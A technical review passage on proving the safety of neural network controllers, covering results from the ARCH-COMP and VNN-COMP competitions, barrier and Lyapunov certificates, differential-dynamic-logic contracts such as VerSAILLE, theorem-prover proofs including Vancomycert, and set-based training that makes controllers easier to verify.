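VerticalCAS uses nine small networks, one for each previous advisory, to tell a pilot whether to climb, descend or do neither. The intruding aircraft starts about 130 feet below the pilot's aircraft, which is descending towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The vertical distance between them must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds, whichever of the permitted accelerations the pilot chooses.

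None of the tools analysed all the pilot's choices. The organisers allowed two simplifications: the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed both, and JuliaReach only the first:

| Descent rate (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
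| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

The violations also apply to the original specification, because the pilot is allowed to make those choices, so the specification is false for three of the four descent rates. The proofs for 19.5 don't settle the original question, because choosing the worst acceleration at each step need not produce the worst sequence. The acceleration that brings the aircraft closest now may trigger a helpful advisory a second later, while a milder one may not. With up to three choices in each of ten seconds, there are at most 59,049 sequences. If each took CROWN-Reach's 0.3 seconds, checking them all would take about five hours.

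Like the cruise control formula, this formula can be violated without the danger it is meant to rule out. In a near mid-air collision, the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, but the formula checks only the vertical distance. The aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing their horizontal separation, and the test ends after 10 seconds, when they still have 15 seconds left.

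### CartPole and spacecraft docking

In CartPole, a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole. The cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero from the eighth second to the tenth. The controller runs every 0.02 seconds, so the analysis has to cover 500 control steps, ten times as many as for cruise control. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the computed sets too large for most tools.

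CORA proved the property after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. CROWN-Reach has an "unknown" verdict for a benchmark listed as "Balancing", which is presumably CartPole because no other benchmark on the list matches.

Nobody proved the docking benchmark. A small spacecraft approaches a larger one, and its speed limit depends on the distance between them:

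speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

The organisers blame this nonlinear specification, the only one of its kind in the competition, since the plant itself is simple. The starting set probably adds to the difficulty. At the nearest starting point the distance is 99, so the speed limit is 0.403, and the highest starting speed is 0.396. The worst start is therefore within 2% of the limit before the controller acts, and even a slight overestimate produces a false alarm. JuliaReach did find a proof with the range of both starting velocities halved, which lowers the highest starting speed to about half the limit.

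### When the feedback is continuous

immrax handles only continuous feedback, and on the single pendulum this changes the answer. The angle starts between 1 and 1.175 and must be between 0 and 1 from half a second onwards. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. With continuous feedback, a run from the upper corner of the starting set is still outside the safe range after half a second. Both verdicts can be correct. They also suggest that the original system passes only narrowly, if a change in timing of a twentieth of a second is enough to make it fail.

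The attitude control result is less clear. Sasaki and colleagues list the specification as violated for immrax in their table, but write in their text that immrax verified it. In their closing discussion, they name attitude control as a case where continuous feedback can change the outcome, which supports the table. But the benchmark's stated aim is to show that the specification "does not hold", even though three tools proved that it does. Someone who took that wording literally might have entered a successful proof as a violation. Until the developers clear this up, it seems best not to count the result.

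### Little change since 2025

The competition has used the same 12 benchmarks since 2024. NNV and the other four tools all took part in the 2025 competition (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). Sasaki and colleagues call the set of verdicts "essentially unchanged" for the four tools that returned in 2026.

JuliaReach became faster after its developers rewrote the libraries that handle Taylor models. Its running time fell from 40 minutes to 14 for the double pendulum, and from 232 seconds to 66 for the cart on a spring.

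The verdicts may be unchanged because little was left to prove, not because the field has stalled. Tools had already settled nearly every problem on the list, with docking, full CartPole and the slowest descent in VerticalCAS the main exceptions. The organisers now want harder benchmarks, with larger networks and more complex plants. The current controllers have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

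### The open-loop competition

VNN-COMP ranks its tools. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits in a benchmark can total at most six hours. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses far more points than a correct one earns. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which makes a benchmark with 12 questions count as much as one with 1,080.

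In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew, which left seven ranked tools. There were 16 benchmarks in the regular track, for which at least half of the participants had voted, and 9 in the extended track. These are the scores that Kaulen and colleagues report for the regular track, out of a possible 1,600, together with the places for 2026:

| Tool | Score in 2025 | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
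|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,567 | 1 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430 | 2 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 1,228 | 3 | 3 |
| CORA | 987 | 4 | 6 |
| NNV | 796 | 5 | 5 |
| nnenum | 740 | 6 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 593 | 7 | 12 |

α,β-CROWN gave 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. Its score was even higher in a second count, which the organisers made because some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another, due to rounding. When they allowed an error of one in a million, α,β-CROWN scored the full 1,600, so no other tool beat it on any of the 16 benchmarks. NNV and nnenum swapped places in that count.

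*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger event, with 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. The regular track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. Under new rules for near misses, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. If its output misses the required range by at most 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points but can't overturn another tool's proof.

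α,β-CROWN won again, but the more surprising result was second place. Vibecheck is a new tool by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who developed it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It combines known methods, including linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers describe as "maybe new". It finished ahead of tools that had taken years to develop. NeuralSAT's developers list the same version of their code in both years, so its fall from second to fourth probably reflects new rivals and new benchmarks.

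Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, and never splits the problem into cases. It still came ninth, above four other tools. That may mean many of the questions are easy, but SuperSimple also attempted every benchmark, while nnenum attempted only about half of the regular ones.

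### Why are the closed-loop networks so much smaller?

The largest network in VNN-COMP is VGG-16, an image classifier with 150,528 inputs. Its 18 questions allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. α,β-CROWN has proved many properties of the TinyImageNet classifier, which is a safer example of what the tools can verify because the competition may include questions they can't answer. The figures for the two closed-loop controllers below follow from their layer sizes, assuming that the quadrotor's network takes all 12 state variables as input.

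| Network | What the question covers | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Network alone | 138 million | 150,528 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | Network alone | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| ACAS Xu | Network alone | 13,000 | 5 |
| Quadrotor controller | 50 rounds of the loop | 9,300 | 12 |
| Cruise controller | 50 rounds of the loop | 1,800 | 5 |
| Safety certificates (cersyve) | Networks and plant model together | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
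| Stability of a quadrotor model (LSNC-ReLU) | Networks and plant model together | 275 | 6 |

A network can be easier to verify than its number of parameters suggests. James Ferlez contributed networks with up to 67 million parameters to VNN-COMP, but they have only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero because he converted the networks from a more compact form that most verifiers can't read.

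Part of the gap comes from repetition. The quadrotor's controller executes 50 times in each run of the system, so each run involves 9,600 neurons and about 470,000 parameters, plus 50 stretches of nonlinear motion. Counted this way, the problem is much closer in size to the image classifiers.

The questions also differ between image classifiers and closed loops. A typical question about a classifier is whether the correct label still gets the highest score after tiny changes to one picture, such as 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel. The bounds can be quite loose as long as they answer that. In a closed loop, the tool needs a good description of all the commands, because any looseness carries over into the next set of states. CLIPPER's results on the unicycle also support this distinction, since the plant caused most of the error.

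The last two rows of the table support this explanation. These benchmarks belong to VNN-COMP, so the fastest open-loop tools can work on them, but each question includes a model of the plant, and the networks are no larger than those in ARCH-COMP. This evidence is only suggestive, because the benchmarks' proposers chose the network sizes and simple control tasks rarely need large networks. CLIPPER's partial results on the camera-based braking system also suggest that a thousand neurons is not a hard limit.

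The two competitions may become more similar. VNN-COMP's old file format could not express properties that involve applying the same network several times, as a control loop does. The format introduced in 2026 can, and it also allows nonlinear operations. That year's extended track included a nonlinear cruise control benchmark with 50 questions. ARCH-COMP still has no standard format for closed-loop problems and describes its specifications in plain text.

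### What a competition cannot show

The participants largely choose their own tests. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may favour some tools. In VNN-COMP, the teams vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and many propose their own. The α,β-CROWN team contributed seven of the 25 benchmarks in 2025, one of them with outside collaborators. For its CIFAR-100 benchmark, the team removed the images that plain linear bounds could already handle. This is a reasonable way to make a test harder, but it also removes problems on which simpler tools could have scored. Six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 report belong to teams that entered. Automatic scoring and public results limit bias in the scores but don't affect which benchmarks are chosen.

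Tuning is a bigger concern for anyone who wants to use these tools. CORA's developers adjusted its parameters for every ARCH-COMP benchmark. For each problem, JuliaReach's developers chose an error tolerance, the lengths of the polynomials and a way to divide the starting set, such as 3 by 1 by 7 by 1 pieces for the unicycle. The developers knew the exact problems in advance and have now had three years with them. The reported times leave out the hours or days that people spent finding good settings. VNN-COMP is somewhat stricter, because in 2025 participants had to fix their parameters before the organisers published the final questions, although they already knew most of the networks. An engineer with a new system should expect slower proofs and more "unknown" verdicts than the tables show.

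The starting sets are also tiny. The unicycle starts in a square with sides of 0.05, with a range of 0.01 for both its heading and its speed, and has to drive about 10 units to its goal. Covering a 10 by 10 area at every heading, for that one narrow range of speeds, would require about 25 million such sets. At JuliaReach's 7 seconds per set, the computation would take more than five years, assuming the controller works from all of those places, which nobody has shown.

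The proofs also cover only short runs. The longest run that any tool proved for a full starting set is 20 seconds, for the cart on a spring, whose controller acts only once a second. The cruise control proof covers 5 seconds and 50 commands, whereas the same controller would issue 36,000 commands in an hour on the motorway.

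## Can safety be proved for all time?

A proof that covers a finite number of steps, however large, does not show that the system stays safe afterwards. Suppose a faulty controller makes the state of the one-variable example grow by 1% at every step instead of halving it. From any start between -1 and 1, the state then stays within the limit of 2 for 69 steps, so a 50-step analysis could correctly return "verified". The state can exceed the limit at step 70.

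Induction avoids this. It needs a set of states with three properties:

- The set contains every allowed start.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- From any state in the set, the next state is also in the set.

The third property makes such a set an invariant set. A system that starts in the set is still there after one step, and therefore after every later step. Checking the property requires analysing only one step.

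### One step of the one-variable example

The first set to try is the starting set, the interval from -1 to 1. Linear bounds put the next state between -0.75 and 0.75, which is inside the interval, so the interval is invariant and the system is safe for all time. Plain interval analysis can't show this because it enlarges every interval around zero by half, here to the range from -1.5 to 1.5.

Splitting the interval at zero helps. If x lies between 0 and 1, N(x) lies between -1 and 0, so the next state lies between -0.5 and 1. By symmetry, the other half leads to states between -1 and 0.5. Both ranges are inside the original interval, so two pieces are enough to prove safety for all time, while forward analysis needs about 320 million for just 50 steps. The inductive check needs far fewer pieces because it always starts from the same set, so the error of one step never feeds into the next.

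A reachability tool can sometimes use the same argument. If the set of states it computes for a later step lies inside the starting set, the sets it has already computed contain every state the system can reach after that step. This works only for systems that return to their starting set, which excludes a car driving to a goal.

For most plants, a box is not invariant. If a robot is at the edge of its permitted positions and moving outwards, its next position is outside, whatever the controller does. An invariant set has to leave out such combinations of position and velocity. With six or twelve state variables, nobody can draw the right shape by hand, so researchers describe the set with a function.

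### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function h that is positive on the invariant set. In discrete time, the conditions are:

- h(x) > 0 for every allowed start x.
- h(x) ≤ 0 for every unsafe state x.
- If h(x) > 0, then h(next x) > 0.

In continuous time there is no next state, so the third condition concerns the rate at which h changes as the system moves. If π is the controller and dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), the condition is

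∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ -α h(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0

for some fixed α > 0, where ∇h is the gradient of h. The certificate may fall, but it has to fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero. After time t it is still at least e^(-αt) times its starting value, so it never gets to zero. Li and colleagues use this form of the rate condition. α,β-CROWN can check it because the tool can bound gradients as well as values.

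For the one-variable example, h(x) = 4 - x² works. It is at least 3 on the starting set and negative on the unsafe states. One step changes it to 4 - 0.25x², which is never smaller than 4 - x². If the network responds continuously, so that dx/dt = -x, then h changes at the rate 2x², which is never negative.

The certificate is often a neural network too, since networks can approximate any continuous function. A ReLU network has kinks where its gradient jumps, which complicates the continuous-time condition. If a check uses a stricter condition than necessary, a valid candidate may fail it. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) give a condition that holds exactly when a ReLU network is a valid barrier certificate, in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*. Their check can therefore prove a candidate invalid as well as valid, which they believe no earlier method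 could do.

### Lyapunov functions

A barrier certificate shows that the system stays out of trouble. A Lyapunov function V shows that it also settles at a target state x*. On an invariant set around x*, the conditions are:

- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x.
- In discrete time, V(next x) ≤ (1 - κ) V(x).
- In continuous time, ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ -κ V(x).

Here κ is a fixed positive number. Engineers often think of V as a kind of energy that the system loses over time. In the one-variable example, V = x² falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so κ = 0.75. With continuous feedback, V changes at a rate of -2x², so κ = 2.

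Sets of the form V(x) < ρ are natural candidates for the invariant set, because a system whose V is falling can't leave them. But α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. Li and colleagues get round this by choosing a box and asking the verifier to show, for every x in it, that at least one of these holds:

- V(x) ≥ ρ.
- V(next x) ≤ (1 - κ) V(x), and the next state is also in the box.

States with V(x) ≥ ρ pass automatically, so the proof can still succeed if the motor is too weak to recover from some corner of the box, as long as V is at least ρ there. If the remaining states, where V(x) < ρ, include every allowed start and no unsafe state, the same proof establishes safety.

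In continuous time, both sides of the inequality are zero at the target, which is another exact tie. The proof therefore leaves out a small set V(x) < c₁ around the target, and shows that every trajectory starting with V(x) ≤ c₂ enters this set in finite time and stays there. The verifier must also check that wherever V(x) ≤ c₂ on a face of the box, the motion points inwards or along the face. Otherwise the system could leave the region that the proof covers.

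Such checks can take a lot of computing. The 22-hour run on a quadrotor model by Zhou and colleagues was one of them.

### The learner and the verifier

Finding a certificate is usually harder than checking one. The older approach is to search for a polynomial by convex optimization. The common approach for neural certificates is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes how a learner fits a candidate to sample states, and a verifier either proves that the conditions hold everywhere or returns a counterexample, which is added to the samples for the next round.

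Suppose a closed loop takes the state (p, v) to (1.5v, 0.5p). The learner looks for a Lyapunov function of the form p² + wv² by choosing the weight w.

- The learner tries w = 1. The verifier finds the state (0, 1), where V rises from 1 to 2.25. To avoid this, w must be more than 2.25.
- The learner tries w = 5. The verifier finds (1, 0), where V rises from 1 to 1.25. To avoid this, w must be less than 4.
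- The learner tries w = 3. The new value is 2.25v² + 0.75p², which is exactly 0.75 times the old one. The verifier proves the condition for every state, with κ = 0.25.

To train a neural certificate, the learner adjusts thousands of weights by gradient descent, and each sample where a condition fails adds to the training loss. The verifier may be a general solver such as dReal or a branch-and-bound tool. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that general solvers scale poorly to deep networks. Some researchers therefore compress the trained certificate into a simpler network before verifying it.

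*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) generalises this approach. A neural proof consists of a proof rule, which lists the conditions for a given property, and a trained network that meets them. The learner needs only samples of the system's behaviour, but the verifier needs its full equations. Abate also describes work by Edwards and colleagues in which the loop trains the controller and the certificate together, so a counterexample can change either.

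The loop is not guaranteed to end. In the example, each counterexample ruled out a range of weights, but with thousands of weights there may always be another candidate that fits all the samples and fails somewhere else. Li and colleagues report that the loop typically needs a specially designed starting point, and that even a valid result may be hard to verify.

### Gusts and random noise

If a disturbance has a known limit, small changes to the conditions are enough. Li and colleagues allow V to gain a little at each step:

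V(next x) ≤ (1 - κ) V(x) + d

where d is the most that any permitted disturbance can add. If V is at most ρ now, it is at most (1 - κ)ρ + d after the step, and this is no more than ρ as long as d ≤ κρ. In the one-variable example, suppose a gust can push the state by up to 1 after each halving. With V = |x|, κ is 0.5 and d is 1, so the interval from -2 to 2 is still invariant. Any stronger gust could take the system past the limit.

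Unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, can push the system out of any bounded set, so the certificate has to bound the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe. The usual certificate is a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 on every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. The values of B along a run form a supermartingale, which behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or unfavourable. A gambler who starts with 0.1 has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1, because a higher chance would make the game favourable. Likewise, if B is at most 0.1 on the starting set, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most 10%.

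Suppose the controller halves x three times out of four, and a gust doubles it otherwise. After a step, the average of |x| is 0.875 times its old value, so B = |x|/2 meets the rule. B is at most 0.5 on the starting set, which bounds the risk at 50%. Raising |x|/2 to the power 1.585 also meets the rule and lowers the bound to one third. The true risk is at most one in nine. How tight the bound is therefore depends heavily on which certificate the search finds.

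In this example, the gusts shrink along with x. If noise of a fixed strength continues forever, a system will usually leave any bounded set eventually, so no useful bound exists for all time. Abate lists related rules for other properties, such as reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states.

### Contracts

Another approach is to analyze the plant separately from the network. A control barrier function requires only that some available command satisfies the rate condition in each state. Whether one does depends on the plant and its motors, not on the network. A contract builds on this idea. Someone first works out which commands are safe in each state, and a verifier then checks that the network always chooses one of them.

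Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a logic for the first half. In a dL model of a car, the controller might choose any permitted action, the physics then runs for a while, and this repeats any number of times. The proof shows that every run is safe, whichever permitted actions the controller chooses. *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) explains that attempting the proof also reveals which actions need conditions. If the model lets the car accelerate at any time, the proof can't succeed until someone adds a test on the distance to the obstacle. The soundness of KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for dL, depends on fewer than 2,000 lines of code.

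Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, illustrate this with a car that follows another one. The car in front drives at constant speed. Let d be the gap, s the closing speed, B the strongest braking and T the longest time between commands. The invariant is that the gap is positive and at least as long as the stopping distance:

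d > 0 and d ≥ s²/(2B)

The car may always brake fully. It may hold its speed if d - sT > s²/(2B), so that it can still stop after the next command. Any other acceleration is allowed if the gap and speed will satisfy the same condition T seconds later and the gap doesn't close in between.

Teuber and colleagues set B to 100 and T to 0.1. If the gap is 5 and the closing speed is 25, the stopping distance is about 3.1, so the state is inside the invariant. Holding the speed would leave a gap of 2.5 after the next interval, which is less than the stopping distance. The formula therefore requires the car to brake at about 22 or more, out of the available 100.

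VerSAILLE, the method in their paper, turns this into a question about the network alone, which is whether it can output a forbidden command in any state in the invariant. If it can't, every step preserves the invariant, and the car never hits the one in front, however long the trip. The check considers only one run of the network for each state, and the verifier doesn't have to follow the physics. After retraining, only this check has to be repeated.

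This question contains squares, which most network verifiers don't accept. Teuber and colleagues' algorithm, Mosaic, works in stages:

- It encloses each curve between straight pieces and divides the inputs into regions accordingly. For example, it can replace the stopping distance by 12.5 for closing speeds up to 50 and by 50 for speeds up to 100.
- It gives each region to nnenum, an existing verifier for linear questions, which returns every part of the region that may contain a violation.
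- Within each of these parts the network is a single linear function. An exact solver for polynomials then checks whether the violation is real, using only the few input variables.

The exact check makes Mosaic complete for ReLU networks and polynomial conditions over a bounded range of inputs. It is a decision procedure in the strict sense for these contract questions, although its worst-case running time is exponential in the number of neurons.

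### Results for cars

Teuber and colleagues trained two neural networks for cruise control, one with two layers of 64 neurons and the other with four. Checking a network took between 47 seconds and 5 minutes. The larger network output forbidden commands in about 3% of its input space, and some of these commands led to crashes in simulation. After two more rounds of training focused on that part of the input space, the tool proved the network safe except at gaps below 0.08, where Teuber and colleagues suggest using a separate emergency brake.

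Teuber and colleagues also gave the larger network to four closed-loop tools, with only 0.009% of the states that their own tool covered. NNV proved safety for 0.1 seconds, and CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR proved nothing. The comparison somewhat favors VerSAILLE, because its developers chose the settings and the tools come from the 2022 competition. CORA and JuliaReach can also prove safety on the competition's cruise-control benchmark in seconds, for a narrow set of starting states. But more computing time alone would not have let the tools match VerSAILLE. When Teuber and colleagues tried to prove the invariant with NNV, they had to approximate the invariant's curved edge with straight lines. With one choice of approximation, NNV "verified" the network known to cause crashes, because the approximation left out the states closest to the edge, where mistakes are most likely.

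A third controller steered an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but the analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because some unlikely gusts could make it fail.

### Results for aircraft

The most demanding test was vertical collision avoidance, which uses one network for each previous advisory. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons, or 270 ReLUs. When the paper appeared, comparable work on safety for all time had handled at most 30 neurons. An earlier dL proof by Jeannin and colleagues determined which advisories were permitted. The analysis assumed an intruder in level flight, a height difference of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

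| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | proved | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | proved | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 feet per minute | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
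| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

The long times are for listing every unsafe region, but the first violation always turned up within an hour and a half, and once within three minutes. In one encounter, the pilot is climbing on the network's advice when the advice suddenly changes to a descent, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. For "do not climb", the approximations alone produced false alarms, and the proof needed the exact check to succeed.

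The two proofs cover less than "safe for all time" suggests. They leave out the advisory "clear of conflict", as Jeannin and colleagues' proof did. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found violations for these two networks as well. The system can also switch from a safe network to an unsafe one after a new advisory, so an all-time proof for the whole system would have to cover every network it can switch to.

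In an earlier paper, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian (2019) combined network verifiers with reachable sets and found that networks for either horizontal or vertical manoeuvres can be proven safe, assuming tight bounds on how the aircraft respond. Relaxing those bounds led to potentially unsafe encounters. This result therefore doesn't contradict the later, less favourable one, but the two show how much a safety proof depends on the assumed behaviour of pilot and aircraft.

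### Joining the two halves by machine

In VerSAILLE, KeYmaera X checks the proof about the physics and a network verifier checks the network. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya, Teuber and colleagues (2026) object that only a pen-and-paper argument connects the two, so nothing guarantees that both tools worked on the same property. They address this with Vehicle, a language in which an engineer writes the network's property once. Vehicle translates it into queries for the verifier Marabou and into definitions for an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a human-written proof.

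Their main example is a car that must stay on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step the wind changes by at most 1, and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The network receives the new sensor reading s and the previous one r, and outputs a change in velocity u. It has to satisfy

|u + 2s - r| < 1.25 whenever s and r are between -3.25 and 3.25

It takes only a few lines to see why this is enough. Let p be the car's position and q its previous one. The car has just moved by p - q, so with no change in the wind its next position would be p + (p - q) + u. This can be rewritten as

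2(p - s) - (q - r) + (u + 2s - r)

The first two terms are sensor errors and come to at most 0.5 + 0.25. The last is less than 1.25, so the total is less than 2. The wind adds at most 1, which keeps the car within 3 units of the centre. The next reading is then within 3.25, and the same argument applies again.

Daggitt and colleagues checked a proof of this theorem in four provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. All four versions model the car as moving in discrete steps. They also used Rocq to prove a medical device with continuous dynamics safe for all time, which they believe is a first for a general-purpose prover.

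### Vancomycert

Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach in *Vancomycert* to vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration is too high and fail to cure the infection if it is too low. Every 12 hours, a network chooses a dose from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They prove that the concentration never exceeds a limit, C_safe.

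After a dose D, the model's concentration rises to a peak and then decays:

C(D, t) = D × k_a / (V(k_a - k_e)) × (e^(-k_e t) - e^(-k_a t))

Here k_a is the rate of absorption, k_e the rate of elimination and V the volume in which the drug spreads. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose, so it can be written as KD, where K depends only on the patient. If c is the concentration when the network runs and f(c) is the dose it chooses, the property is

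c + K f(c) ≤ C_safe

For example, if the limit is 20 and the drug concentration in the blood is 14, the peak from the new dose may add at most 6. If the previous dose has passed its peak, the drug already in the blood can only decline, so the total stays below the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies again. Although the physiology involves exponentials, the property is linear in c and the dose, so Marabou can check it.

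Rocq verified that the property implies the theorem for any number of doses and for all patients in a clinical range. It assumes that the network has the property, an axiom that Vehicle supplies from Marabou's verdict. The exponentials in K are irrational, so a separate program calculates upper and lower bounds for them, and the result also depends on these bounds. The model treats the body as a single well-mixed volume, and the network receives the exact concentration.

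Two details in the paper also need correcting or explaining. When k_a is greater than k_e, the printed rule for rounding the exponentials up or down rounds the wrong way and slightly underestimates the peak, though the specification file may well have it right. The printed formula for the total adds up the doses but leaves out any drug that was in the blood before the first one.

The theorem covers only overdoses. A network that never gave any vancomycin would satisfy it, just as a car that always brakes satisfies the cruise control contract. Proving that the patient receives enough would require a second property.

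### Effort, plants and failed proofs

Learned certificates need the least human work per system. An engineer supplies the equations, a region and the shape of the certificate, and the loop, if it succeeds, produces the certificate. A contract needs either an expert to prove it or a published proof that fits the plant. Jeannin and colleagues' work on aircraft was a full research project, but anyone can now reuse it for new networks. A general-purpose theorem prover also requires someone to write the induction and often parts of the underlying mathematics. Daggitt and colleagues had to build a library for tensors, the arrays of numbers that networks work with, before they could state network properties in Rocq.

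The order is roughly reversed for the plants each approach can cover. α,β-CROWN accepts sines, products and many other functions, but the number of boxes it must check tends to grow quickly with the number of state variables. dL can handle differential equations that have no explicit solution, because its proofs use how the invariant changes along the motion. VerSAILLE's theory covers sigmoid networks, but the tool handles only ReLU networks and polynomial conditions. A theorem prover can in principle handle anything a person can prove, including all patients in a range at once, but the published examples so far have simple dynamics. All of these approaches need equations for the plant.

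If the learner and verifier run out of time, the system could still be safe or unsafe. A counterexample shows only that the candidate is not a certificate. In the example above, w = 1 failed but w = 3 worked. Because reachability is undecidable, whatever checkable kind of certificate is used, some safe systems have none. Abate cites theorems that, for certain properties of random systems, a suitable supermartingale exists whenever the property holds. Even then, the search may fail because the function is too complicated for the network that is supposed to represent it.

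A broken contract is more informative, because it comes with a state and a command that an engineer can examine, but it doesn't prove that the system is unsafe. The network may never bring the system to that state, or the contract may forbid commands that would have done no harm. Teuber and colleagues therefore simulated the cruise controller from the regions their tool had found, and some runs ended in a crash. They say the main obstacle to further case studies is now a shortage of neural network controllers that are safe for all time.

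## Can a controller be trained so that it is easier to prove safe?

Ordinary training does not account for the later safety proof. A designer who wants a proof can penalise networks whose outputs are hard to bound, allow only weights that keep the system safe, or choose a network structure that is easy to analyse. If the proof still fails, the designer may be able to use its details to find which commands to change.

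### Why equally good controllers differ

The controller in the one-variable example outputs -x, and both of its ReLUs are unstable between -1 and 1, since their inputs can have either sign there. For x ≥ -1, a network with a single neuron gives the same output:

M(x) = 1 - ReLU(x + 1)

This ReLU is active everywhere between -1 and 1, so linear bounds on M are exact and a verifier doesn't need to split the ReLU into cases. The two controllers behave identically from every allowed initial state, but M is easier to verify.

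Steep slopes also make proofs harder. The controller -3x halves the distance to zero at each step, as -x does, but overshoots to the other side. If its network is 3N(x), the gaps between the linear bounds are three times as wide. With lower lines of slope 1/2, the computed set then grows by a quarter at each step, whereas for N(x) it shrinks by a quarter. The steeper controller is also more sensitive to small changes in the state. A sensor error of 0.1 shifts the next state by 0.05 with -x and by 0.15 with -3x.

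### The navigation benchmark

The reach-avoid benchmark in Sasaki and colleagues' report, in which a robot has to get past an obstacle to its goal, measures how much training matters. It has two controllers with the same architecture, two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One comes from standard reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The training of the other used whole sets of states instead of single states. These are the times in seconds that each tool needed for a proof:

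| Tool | Standard training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 | 2.3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 | 22.5 |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | no result | 32.6 |

CORA could prove the standard controller safe only by repeatedly splitting the starting set. CROWN-Reach split the set into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the other.

CORA's speed-up factor of about 180 is probably not typical. Its developers also helped to invent the training method, which shrinks zonotopes, and these are closely related to the sets that CORA computes. CROWN-Reach, which bounds the network with linear functions instead, sped up by a factor of six. In Akinwande and colleagues' discrete-time comparison, the factors were about 36 for CORA and 8 for CLIPPER. So other tools benefit too, though all these figures come from one task.

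### Training on sets

*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) introduced the method for networks that learn from labelled examples. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to controllers. Each training step works roughly like this:

- Surround the current state with a box of radius ε, the largest sensor error to allow for.
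- Push the box through the network as a zonotope, replacing each activation function by a straight line plus an interval for the error.
- Add up the ordinary loss at the centre of the output set and a penalty for the width of the set.
- Adjust the weights to reduce the total.

The penalty is (η/ε) ln(width), and the designer chooses η. For the commands -x and -3x, the exact widths are 2ε and 6ε, so the steeper controller's penalty is larger by (η/ε) ln 3. The computed width also includes the error intervals, so the penalty can fall when an unstable neuron becomes stable.

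Wendl and colleagues compared training on sets with adversarial training, which finds the individual sensor errors that do the most harm and trains the network to withstand them. The resulting controllers coped well with the kind of attack used in their training. But the reward that CORA could guarantee for them was no better than for ordinary controllers, because a proof has to cover every possible error. With training on sets, CORA could verify controllers for sensor errors up to nine times as large. NNV also proved the set-trained navigation controller safe, in 32 minutes, but failed to prove the standard one safe.

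The extra training time is moderate. Ten rounds of training on the navigation task took 2.4 seconds with the standard method and 4.4 seconds with sets. Reinforcement learning often uses a second network, the critic, to estimate future rewards. Sending the sets through the critic as well raised the time to 12.4 seconds.

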